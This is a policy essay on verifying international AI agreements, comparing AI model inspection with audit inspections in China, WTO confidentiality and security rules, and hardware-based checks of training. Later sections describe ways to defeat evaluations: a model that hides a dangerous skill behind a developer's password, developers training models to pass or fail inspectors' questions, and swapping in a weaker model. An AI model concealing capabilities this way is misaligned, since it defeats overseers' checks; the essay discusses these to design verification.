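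The timing of negotiations also matters. Chemical companies could prepare for inspections because they had helped to write the rules, while Brazil had already built its first cascades and had to put up panels. It could then redesign the casings for the rest of the plant. AI companies could keep military work on separate computers, or store test results apart from the methods that produced them. This would be far cheaper to do while planning a data centre than after an intelligence agency has started using it.

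The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest on measurement. Inspectors can weigh uranium, so if some goes missing, the accounts show a gap unless the operator hid it from the start. A model's weights are a file, and a thief can copy them without leaving any less behind. In this respect they are more like a drug company's microbes than uranium.

A model's abilities also don't have to match what went into it. Inspectors who know how much uranium entered a plant, and how far it was enriched, can calculate the most bomb fuel the plant could have made from it. But two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in ability, and the developer may later improve either one with better instructions, new software tools or a little more training. Inspectors would probably have to re-examine a model after every major update, and each visit could renew the host government's worry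 about what secrets they might take home.

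## What happened when auditors and trade panels asked for the records of state-backed firms

For more than a decade China refused to let American inspectors read the full files of Chinese accounting firms, partly because the files might contain state secrets. It began allowing this in 2022, and the inspections were still going on in October 2026. The inspectors were reviewing financial audits rather than weapons, but some of the files concerned large state-owned companies. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments have shown panels some of their aircraft makers' most valuable secrets while keeping the right to withhold anything related to their security.

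### The dispute over audit papers

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to check the work of auditors whose clients sell shares to the American public. Its inspectors read auditors' working papers, which include bank confirmations, contracts, notes of meetings and other evidence behind the auditors' opinions. The papers can show a company's customers, prices and plans. If the client is a state oil company or a telephone network, they may also contain information its government considers secret.

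Most governments allow these inspections. In the Federal Register, the PCAOB reported that foreign audit regulators had cooperated "with rare exceptions". Skadden's *SEC Approves PCAOB Rule Establishing Framework for Determinations* (2021) lists the laws behind these exceptions, including state secrecy, commercial secrecy, banking secrecy and data protection laws. Some countries also have "gatekeeper" laws, which let an auditor hand over its papers only through a local regulator. A 2009 Chinese regulation required auditors to keep their papers in China and left on-site inspections mainly to Chinese regulators.

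In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law and oversees the PCAOB, demanded papers from Deloitte's Shanghai firm about Longtop, a Chinese software company accused of fraud. Deloitte replied that handing them over could expose its staff to prosecution under Chinese secrecy law. In January 2014 an SEC judge ruled that the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks should be barred from auditing American-listed companies for six months. The firms settled a year later for $500,000 each, after the Chinese securities regulator had begun giving the SEC some of the papers. The SEC now had evidence for particular investigations, but the PCAOB still couldn't carry out routine inspections.

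In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress responded that December by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's securities if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The auditors' clients now faced the penalty, and they had much more influence in Beijing than the auditors did.

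The PCAOB made its first finding of obstruction on 16 December 2021. It had never fully inspected an accounting firm based in mainland China, according to Mondaq. The board complained that Chinese authorities "persistently" took positions that stopped cooperation agreements from being completed or carried out (Thomson Reuters, 2021). National Law Review counted up to 200 Chinese companies at risk of delisting.

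### Eight audits in Hong Kong

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) gives the three conditions for complete access:

1. The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations it examines, without consulting Chinese authorities.
2. Its inspectors can see complete working papers and keep the information they need.
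3. It can interview, and take testimony from, everyone involved in the audits.

The two governments described the deal differently. China's securities regulator stressed that the Americans would receive documents through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. Both descriptions can be true, with the Americans deciding what to ask for and Chinese officials delivering it. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, also mentioned "view-only" procedures, under which inspectors could read targeted information, such as personal data, but not take it away. The PCAOB had used this form of managed access in other countries.

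The PCAOB then tested the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. It chose kinds of audits that China had previously refused to open, including audits of large state-owned companies and of companies in sensitive industries. Neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities knew what it had selected until the protocol was signed.

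Inspectors started with five audits. They then added two more, one at each firm, in which the firm had done only part of the work for another auditor. They added an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. The ability to add files during a visit is valuable because it can expose a host who has prepared only the requested files. The inspectors read thousands of pages. They asked for documents to be transferred in two batches, halfway through and at the end, and Chinese authorities met both deadlines. According to the PCAOB, nobody withheld or redacted anything.

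On 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction, but its chair, Erica Williams, warned that this was not a "clean bill of health" for the firms (PCAOB, 2022). In May 2023 the board published inspection reports showing serious deficiencies in all four audits inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC. That November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million (PCAOB, *All International Updates*). Much of that total was for staff at two PwC firms sharing answers to internal training tests, which had little to do with state secrets.

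### Screening the papers first

China's securities regulator, finance ministry, archives administration and secrecy bureau replaced the 2009 regulation in February 2023, according to China Daily's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023). The new rules took effect on 31 March and apply both to companies that list abroad directly and to those that list through a foreign holding company, as many Chinese technology companies do.

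A company must now check a document before giving it to an auditor, a bank or a foreign regulator. If the document contains a state secret or a government body's work secret, the company needs approval from the responsible authority and must notify the secrecy bureau. If the company isn't sure whether it does, it must ask for a ruling, which other companies have no clear right to get. The company also gives its auditor a written statement of how it handled sensitive material.

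The new rules dropped the line that left on-site inspections mainly to Chinese regulators. Foreign inspections now go through what Digital Policy Alert's *China* calls a "cross-border regulatory cooperation mechanism", and a company needs official consent before it cooperates with an inspection. Working papers must still stay in China unless officials approve their removal.

Together, these changes move the decision about what is secret to an earlier stage, which foreign inspectors never see. If companies remove state secrets before the auditor starts work, the auditor's file shouldn't contain any, and Chinese officials can let the inspectors read all of it.

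### Everything, or everything that remained?

The PCAOB says its inspectors saw everything, and it has good evidence. They chose the files themselves, deliberately picked ones China had refused to open, and questioned the people who had done the work. Removing a page from a finished file would also have been risky. American rules then gave auditors 45 days after their report to complete the file, after which they had to explain any additions and could not delete anything. Auditors do sometimes cheat, but inspectors know what to look for. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million in a case that involved altered papers.

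The other answer is that the inspectors saw the whole audit file, but the company had already kept state secrets out of it. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents relevant to its accounts and withholds 20 as state secrets. The auditor builds its file from the other 980. Inspectors who read all 980 without redactions can truthfully report complete access to the file, and they may never learn about the other 20 unless the auditor noted that something was missing.

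The high rate of deficiencies doesn't settle whether clients withheld documents. It suggests that nobody had cleaned up the files for the inspectors, and the PCAOB considered it normal for a first inspection. But a deficiency usually means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, and a file could look the same if the client had withheld documents.

The 2023 rules came too late to affect the 2022 test, but the 2009 version already restricted what some companies could show. There were also signs that China might keep its most sensitive companies from being inspected at all. In July 2022 the Financial Times reported that regulators planned to sort American-listed companies by the sensitivity of their data and make the most secretive ones delist. The securities regulator denied it. Three weeks later five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock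 Exchange. One was PetroChina, whose wells were in the database that Xue Feng went to prison over. The PCAOB could still inspect the companies' earlier audits, because it inspects finished work, but it couldn't inspect audits done after they left.

So the PCAOB is probably right about the auditors' files, but it can't know what the companies kept back. This is tolerable for accounts, because an auditor can often confirm that a customer paid without learning what the product does, and an auditor who gets too little evidence is supposed to qualify its opinion or resign. Screening files for secrets would do far more damage to an AI inspection. If a developer removed its cyberattack tests from a file because officials considered them secret, an international body checking for cyberattack ability could read every remaining page and learn nothing about it.

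### A market to withhold

Williams said the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created", and that Congress had made clear that using American capital markets was a privilege. The timing supports her, since years of negotiation and the case against the auditors had produced only partial cooperation, whereas China signed the agreement within a year of the first finding that counted towards a ban. Congress increased the pressure in December 2022 by shortening the period before a ban from three years to two.

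China had its own reasons to sign, since its companies had raised a great deal of money in New York and a mass delisting would have hurt private technology companies that Beijing wanted to succeed. In March 2025, 286 Chinese companies worth about $1.1 trillion were still listed on American exchanges, according to a commission that advises Congress.

But the threat was weakest against the companies closest to the state. PetroChina could do without a New York listing because it was also listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai and had government backing. Many AI developers are in a similar position. Zhipu sold its shares in Hong Kong, so an American trading ban would hardly affect it. Access to chips or cloud computing might give other countries more leverage over a developer than access to a stock exchange does. But the United States already restricts China's access to both, and it can offer to relax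 those restrictions only if it is willing to see Chinese AI improve.

The agreement has outlasted several changes in relations between the two countries. In February 2025 a White House memorandum on investment told officials to reexamine whether the companies covered by the 2020 law met adequate auditing standards, but the inspections continued. In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice finance minister. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the protocol took effect, and reports that the Americans insisted their standards in China were no lower than elsewhere. The Shanghai location matters because the 2022 test had taken place entirely in Hong Kong.

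Access is still not secure. Washington has been stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The PCAOB can also reverse its finding whenever China obstructs its work. This is one of the agreement's better features, since China has to keep cooperating to keep the benefit.

### One country's regulator

The PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation, but it works for one government. The SEC appoints its board, and in January 2026 it named a new chairman and three other new members, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). American politics alone could also end the arrangement. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

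This made enforcement simple. The PCAOB wrote its own definition of complete access, decided for itself whether China had met it, and could count on the SEC to close the market if China had not. An international body for AI would have no market of its own. Its members would have to agree in advance to restrict trade with a state that refused inspection, and then follow through even when some of them profited from that trade. If China and the United States were both members, each would also have a say in whether its own cooperation was good enough.

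In the SEC's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022), Gensler listed the PCAOB's ability to pass information to the SEC among the protocol's main terms. Chinese officials therefore knew that a rival government would get some of the papers, and they accepted this because the papers were about accounts. They would be much less likely to accept the same terms for model evaluations.

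China also got no matching right to inspect American auditors. It didn't need one, because its companies wanted American investors' money and the United States wanted to protect those investors. With AI, each government would probably insist on inspecting the other country's developers in return.

### Nuctech's mailboxes

Access to a large market doesn't always persuade a company to cooperate with investigators. In April 2024 European Commission officials searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a partly state-owned Chinese company that makes scanners for airports and ports, for evidence that Chinese subsidies had given it an unfair advantage. They demanded employees' emails, including some stored in China. Nuctech argued that Chinese law prevented it from handing these over. That August the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand.

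In May 2026 the Chinese government urged people and organisations not to cooperate with the investigation, according to The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026). New Chinese rules also block cooperation with foreign laws that Beijing considers "improper". The American government has told companies that such rules make China riskier for them. China's commerce ministry replied that the rules target no particular country and protect China's sovereignty, security and development, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

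The EU could also withhold something, because it can exclude a subsidised company from public contracts. But it was threatening one company, while the American law threatened up to 200. The EU also went directly to Nuctech, whereas the PCAOB had negotiated terms with the Chinese government that let Chinese officials deliver the papers. Beijing may care about who hands over the papers almost as much as about what they contain. An international body that relied on a developer's consent could easily end up in the Commission's position.

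The Commission can still reach a decision without the emails. When a company doesn't cooperate, EU rules let officials rely on the facts they have, and WTO rules give national subsidy investigators a similar power. The WTO's judges have held that these facts must reasonably replace the missing information, so investigators can't pick the worst assumption as a punishment. The power works because subsidies leave traces in budgets, bank records and prices. An unreleased model may leave very few traces, which would give an AI inspector less to rely on.

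### Locked rooms for Airbus and Boeing

In 2004 the United States complained to the WTO that European governments were illegally subsidising Airbus, and the EU made the same complaint about Boeing. Each case went to a panel of three independent experts. To decide whether subsidies had taken sales from the other company, the panels needed to know what airlines paid for aircraft, what the aircraft cost to build and what the companies expected to earn. Airbus and Boeing are each other's main competitors, so either would have learned a great deal from the other's evidence.

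WTO rules already require governments to keep each other's submissions confidential. Neither company thought this was enough, so the panels adopted procedures with two levels of protection, one for business confidential information and a stricter one for "highly sensitive business information". Only named, approved people could see the highly sensitive material. They read it in designated secure rooms, from paper kept in safes or on computers with no network connection, and couldn't take copies away. Hearings went into closed session when lawyers discussed it. The published reports have blanks where the figures would be.

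The procedures worked well enough for both panels to rule. One found in 2010 that Airbus had received illegal subsidies, and the other found in 2011 that Boeing had too. WTO arbitrators later authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European trade a year, and European tariffs on about $4 billion of American trade. Both governments had good reason to follow the rules, because each wanted to win its own case and each held some of the other's secrets.

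In an earlier dispute over regional jets, Canada refused to give a WTO panel documents about its export bank's financing of Bombardier aircraft, partly because it thought the procedures for protecting them were too weak. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1999 that governments must answer a panel's requests, and that a panel may infer from a refusal that the missing documents would hurt the government's case. The panel had not drawn that inference against Canada, and the Appellate Body let this stand, although it said it might have decided otherwise itself. A government that withholds documents on commercial grounds therefore risks an adverse inference, but it is hard to predict whether a panel will draw one.

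In the Boeing case, the panel also had to consider defence research contracts, because the EU argued that research money from NASA and the Pentagon had helped Boeing build better airliners. Neither side is publicly known to have invoked the WTO's security exception to withhold defence material in either aircraft case. The panels still may not have seen all of it, because a government chooses what to submit, and classified work could stay out of the case if nobody asked about it. The United States did, however, block the start of a WTO procedure for gathering evidence about subsidies. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that the procedure should have started automatically, but that was too late to help the original panel.

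The EU could also argue much of its case from published budgets. It needed to show how much public money had gone to Boeing and what kind of research the money paid for, which didn't require knowing how a fighter's radar worked. An AI panel could probably handle a question about subsidies in the same way, but it would have no published budget to rely on if the question were what a military model can do.

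### When a government may simply refuse

Under the security exception in Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, no member has to supply "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". An ordinary confidentiality claim leads to a discussion of safeguards, such as locked rooms and approved readers, after which the panel sees the document. Article XXI(a) lets a government withhold the document from the panel, and the words "it considers" leave that decision largely to the government.

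Governments have used the clause since the treaty's early days. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against it and asked for details. The United States refused to name the goods it considered most strategic, saying that naming them would harm its security. The other members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions. A government today could use the same reasoning to withhold the list of abilities it tests AI models for.

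For decades it was unclear whether a panel could review a security claim. A panel first ruled on this in April 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia relied on the next clause, Article XXI(b), which covers actions a member considers necessary for its security, but only in certain circumstances, such as a war "or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that the panel had no authority to review its claim.

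The panel disagreed. It held that a panel can check whether there was an emergency, because that is a matter of fact. A member may mostly decide for itself what its essential security interests are and which measures they require, but it must do so in good faith, and the measures must be plausibly related to the emergency. Russia met these requirements and won the case.

A panel can sometimes test a security claim without seeing the secret information behind it. Russia had given very little detail about the emergency, so the panel used public facts, including a United Nations resolution on the conflict with Ukraine and the sanctions that other countries had imposed.

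Later panels have been less accommodating. In 2020 a panel considered a nearly identical exception in the WTO's treaty on intellectual property. It accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found that the emergency had no plausible connection with Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022 panels rejected American security claims over steel and aluminium tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong, because the situations the United States cited were not serious enough to count as emergencies. The United States maintains that only it can judge its own security. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments, so the rulings never became binding.

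All of these rulings concern actions, and no panel is known to have decided how closely it can examine a refusal to provide information under Article XXI(a). The duty of good faith presumably applies there too, because both clauses contain the words "it considers". A panel could then reject an obviously absurd claim, such as a refusal to hand over a document that the government had already published. But Article XXI(a) lacks the list of circumstances, such as war or emergency, that the later panels used to reject the American claims, so a panel would have much less to check.

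It is also unsettled whether a panel may count a government's refusal under Article XXI(a) against it, as a panel could have done with Canada's refusal. Allowing this would make the right to refuse weaker than it appears, but forbidding it would give a government with damaging documents every reason to call them a security matter. Countries drafting an AI agreement could settle the question in the text. For example, they might let a government withhold a file on security grounds while allowing the international body to issue a capability finding based on whatever other evidence it has.

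## How evidence can be shown when a company and a state both claim it as secret

Inspectors rarely need a developer's whole evaluation file. To learn whether a model crossed a threshold, they may need only one number, some of the test questions behind it and a reason to trust both. The file also holds information the company wants to keep from competitors and information its government wants to keep from foreigners. If someone marks the whole file "secret", inspectors can't tell whose permission they need or which pages they might still see.

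### Sorting the claims

An inspection agreement could require the company and the government to mark each item separately. Each mark would name the person or office making the claim, give a reason and set an expiry date. Nobody has tried this procedure on an AI developer. For an invented evaluation file, the marks might look like this:

| Item | Company's claim | Government's claim |
|---|---|---|
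| Total score | Could affect sales; ends when the model goes on sale | None |
| Method of prompting the model | Would help competitors; ends after 12 months | None |
| Questions from an intelligence agency | None | Would reveal what the agency tests for; ends after two years |
| Log of a successful attack on real software | Shows how the company's tools work; ends after 12 months | Would help attackers; ends when the software's maker has fixed the flaw |

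Inspectors could see the score and the prompting method with the company's consent alone. They would have to ask the agency for its questions. They would need consent from both the company and the agency to see the log, but the government's secrecy claim on it might end within weeks.

Separate marks would also make it harder for the company and the government to misuse each other's grounds for secrecy. A company couldn't call an embarrassing result a security matter unless a named official agreed. An official who only wanted to protect the company's sales would have to sign a false security claim. The official could renew an expired claim only by giving a reason again.

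Someone then has to check the security claims. Without reading the item, a reviewer can check whether the official has the necessary authority, whether the agreement accepts the reason given and whether the information is already public. The remaining checks require reading the item. The host would not admit a reviewer from a rival state, and the rival would not believe one from the host's government, so reviewers could come from third countries. The host could be allowed to reject some candidates, and the reviewers could work in a secure room that the host controls.

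Harack and colleagues suggest limiting what people who see secret evidence can pass on by having human assessors send out only a yes or no for each judgment, perhaps using flags visible from far outside the building. A reviewer could use this method to report whether a security claim was justified. The reviewer would still remember the file's contents, so Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. They also consider making assessors live at isolated sites for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases. A reviewer who has read only a few disputed pages would probably need only the milder restrictions.

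A state could defeat the procedure by marking everything as security-sensitive. Its officials would have little reason not to, because they are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for too much caution. Random checks would help detect widespread abuse. If 30 of 100 security claims are unjustified and reviewers read ten at random, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only five are unjustified, the chance falls to about 42%. A state that hides one crucial page would therefore often escape detection, so the body should also choose some of the items for review itself.

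A state has to face consequences when its secrecy claim is found to be false. The body could publish the share of claims that reviewers rejected, and the agreement could cancel a rejected claim so that only the company's consent was needed to open the file. But a state could accept the bad publicity and still refuse to open it.

It could also keep an item off the list, just as Chinese companies could withhold documents from their auditors before the PCAOB's inspectors arrived. Cryptographic commitments would make this harder. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it no longer matches if someone changes the file. A company could send the body a commitment for each test record on the day the record was made, and the body could later pick a few records to open. The company then couldn't quietly edit or replace a record, but it could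 still have run a test without sending a commitment.

### A certificate from a national testing body

A national testing body can examine the model at home and tell the international body only whether the model crossed the threshold. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification. It is the least revealing way to answer the international body's question, because hardly anything else can leak. But the international body has to trust the testing body and the government behind it. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer this method because they can keep their most valuable secrets behind a barrier, while the states relying on the result would prefer to check directly.

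A government is an unreliable source of evidence about its own national champion. It may own shares in the company, use the model in its armed forces or fear that a finding will slow the company down while competitors catch up. The agency that tests the model may also work against the rival state that is asked to trust the result. The NSA, for example, runs the classified American cyber tests. On 8 September 2026, it and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept the NSA's assurance that an OpenAI model was below a threshold.

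Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the models near a threshold have crossed it. A government certifies every model below the threshold as "below", but also gives that certificate to 60% of the models above it. A model with a "below" certificate then has about a 38% chance of having crossed the threshold. If an independent tester did the certifying and missed 10% of the models above the threshold, the chance would be about 9%. A government's certificate that a national champion's model has crossed the threshold is easier to believe, because it usually goes against the government's interests, although a government might exaggerate to impress a rival.

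A certificate's value depends on the certifier's competence as well as its honesty. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the UK AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. Lee and Hedlin add that no federal law specifically requires American companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. An American certificate might therefore rest largely on the company's own tests.

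China has no comparable testing body. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. But in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's article, many of China's best experts work in private institutes that have no power to demand access to companies' models or logs.

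Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service offered to the public, according to Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed in The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. He adds that the rules give no independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory. Beijing could probably obtain the evidence for a certificate, but it has no specialised body with a track record that foreigners could judge.

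### Would rivals or third countries be better witnesses?

If American experts tested Chinese models and Chinese experts tested American ones, each government would at least believe its own people. Harack and colleagues mention a precedent in the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering and has its members evaluate each other. Those evaluators look at laws and institutions, whereas an AI evaluator might see a method worth stealing. A more acceptable arrangement would let the two countries' experts inspect each other's testing bodies, including their staff, equipment and procedures, without seeing any models. This could show that a testing body was competent, but not that it had told the truth about a particular model.

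Britain is well placed to be the third country that does the testing. In April 2026, its AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

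But the institute can test American models only while Washington and the companies allow it. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, which cites Politico's unnamed sources, adds that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute that month. The institute's director told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. But OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

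The interruption seems to have been short. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A tester that needs Washington's goodwill to get the next model to test might hesitate to publish a finding that angers Washington. Beijing would also worry about Britain's intelligence ties with the United States.

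Two testing bodies from third countries might be more convincing than one. The United States could choose one and China the other, and each would run the same sealed test separately. If their results matched, they would be false only if both bodies were wrong or dishonest. But each government would have to admit a body the other trusted, and few countries outside the American alliance system have much experience testing frontier models.

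*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes an intermediary run by several allied countries. It would work inside AI companies, protect their intellectual property from competitors and stay separate from regulators. Under the proposal, the sensitive work would stay within a small coalition and China would join only wider discussions, so the intermediary wouldn't be neutral between the United States and China. But a body for both countries could also be kept separate from regulators, since a company may be more open with a tester that can't fine it or block its product.

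Existing testing bodies mostly share methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but not China. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A common method would make two countries' certificates easier to compare, even if neither country showed the other its test results.

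Close allies go further. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Sensitive reports may go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the announcement. That protects the reports, but an international body couldn't share what it learned this way with most of its members.

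### Reading the records on site

Inspectors who visit the developer can learn much more than they could from a certificate. They can read the test questions, see the score on each one and judge how hard the testers tried. Governments already examine some commercial secrets this way. Harack and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Huawei let governments see source code in tightly controlled rooms.

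The host can ban phones from the room and cover irrelevant pages, much as Brazil covered its centrifuges at Resende, but it can't stop an inspector from remembering what they read. An inspector can understand a test report in an afternoon and might remember a useful trick from it, but Harack and colleagues doubt that people would learn much from training data or model weights beyond what they could learn with their software tools. On-site reading therefore suits evaluations and incident reports better than training data or weights.

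The body has to trust that the company hasn't invented or removed records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could watch the company's researchers run the evaluations, which would make results harder to fake, though the inspectors still might not know whether the researchers were using the right model. This option needs secure rooms and acceptable inspectors but no new technology, so it could begin soon after the two sides agreed on terms.

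### Testing a model that stays with its developer

The body could also run its own test while the model stays on the company's computers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, outside evaluators now rely almost entirely on developers not trying to deceive them. A state protecting its national champion might well try to deceive the body running the test.

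The simplest deception is to supply a weaker model. To prevent this, a chip running in a protected mode can calculate a fingerprint of the model's weights and code and sign it with a secret key built into the chip. Inspectors compare it with a fingerprint taken at the end of training or from the version the company sells. Changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint. Developers often adjust a model between the outside test and its release, so the agreement would also need a way to record permitted changes.

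In late 2024 Nvidia's H100 chips could do this only on one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed the feature to resist advanced physical attacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that a reliable version was one to four years away. Until then, inspectors could ask the public version of a model some of the same questions and check whether it performs similarly.

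The body can test published weights on its own computers, but China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). If so, inspectors will need Chinese developers' cooperation to test the models that matter most.

Testing can leak secrets in both directions. The inspectors see the model's answers, which a rival could use for distillation. The company may see the inspectors' questions and train its next model to do well or badly on them. The inspectors could use fresh questions each time, but good ones take a lot of work to write.

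Even if inspectors test the right model with secret questions, a low score doesn't prove that the model has low ability. Harack and colleagues describe a model with a dangerous skill that appears only after the user enters a password known to its developer. Inspectors might never find this skill with ordinary tests, and further training might not bring it out either. They would have a better chance of finding it if they could train the model themselves and examine its internal workings, but then they would also learn more about how the company built it.

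### Checking a computation without seeing the records

Some questions concern how a company trained a model. The developer might state that it used fewer than a certain number of operations, and the body would want to confirm this without reading the training code or data. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do so in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard:

1. During training, equipment that both sides have checked makes commitments to the code, data and results.
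2. The developer later sends encrypted copies to the neutral data centre.
3. Software that both sides have approved confirms that the copies match the commitments, then repeats randomly chosen parts of the training.
4. Only the answer leaves the building.

More material leaves the country than with the other options, but if everything works, no foreigner can read it. The developer also has to prove that the declared work accounts for all its chip use. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of evidence for this: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

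The totals can be hard to interpret. Chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator might honestly report 10^25 operations when the chips had done 1.5 × 10^25. An agreement would have to say which number counts. Otherwise an operator could do 50% more training than it reported and claim the extra was repeated calculations.

The safeguards can also leak secrets. According to Harack and colleagues, someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can sometimes extract data from it, while totals over longer periods are much safer. A hacker or a state with physical access might also break the protection in the neutral data centre. Either side might therefore want the right to wipe or destroy the computers there if it feared an attack.

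Both governments would have to trust the equipment, and neither may trust chips made by the other side's companies. Inspectors can't practically check every part of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate monitoring devices could use older, simpler chips that the two countries make together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. But they judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today, and that making this possible would take perhaps five years of serious effort.

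In July 2025, Baker and colleagues were similarly cautious, and expected that states could get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. Their methods cover only the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. A developer could run an already trained model on far fewer chips, and a few copies might be enough for a serious cyberattack. The neutral data centre checks only what the developer declares, so the body would also need other ways to look for hidden sites.

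### Did the score cross the threshold?

Suppose the members have agreed on a threshold of 60 on a test of 100 tasks, each of which requires a model to find and exploit a software flaw without help. A developer's records show a score of 71. The body wants to confirm that the model crossed the threshold, first with a developer in California and then with one in Hangzhou. The permissions in this example are those under current law, without a treaty.

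| Method | What foreigners would learn | Permission in Washington | Permission in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National certificate | The model's name and "60 or above" | For a classified test, the agency that ran it must authorise release; for an unclassified one, the testing centre's and probably the company's consent | The government body that ran the test, and the secrecy authorities if the result is a state secret |
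| Reading on site | The score of 71, which tasks the model failed and how the company prompted it | The company's consent for its own test; a licence if the file contains controlled technology | The company's consent and, in practice, an official ruling that the file isn't secret |
| The body's own test | A new score, and the model's answers unless they stay on site | The company's consent; an individual licence if an order like the one on Fable 5 applies | The company's consent and probably official approval, perhaps including a technology export licence |
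| Computation check | "Yes" and the model's fingerprint | The company's consent; possibly export licences for the weights and for the equipment | The company's consent; possibly a technology export licence, and a security assessment if the files contain important data |

In Washington, the company could settle the matter most easily by showing inspectors its own test report. The inspectors could avoid the source code, since reading it might count as a deemed export. If the NSA had supplied any of the test questions, the company would have to remove them or ask for permission to show them. The certificate reveals less but could take longer, because officials would first have to decide whether to release a classified result.

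In China, a company's consent would probably not be enough for any of these methods. Reading the file in Hangzhou avoids sending it abroad, but the inspectors' notes might still need approval under the Data Security Law if Beijing regarded the body as a law enforcement agency. If the model found a new flaw in real software during a test, China's rules would bar the developer from sending details of the flaw to the body. The body could avoid this by testing the model on small programs with planted flaws, although success on these would be weaker evidence that the model could break into real systems.

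If inspectors can choose a new threshold for each yes-or-no question, seven answers are enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100. They could first ask whether the score is at least 50, then halve the remaining range with each question. The agreement should therefore fix the threshold in advance and allow only one answer for each version of a model.

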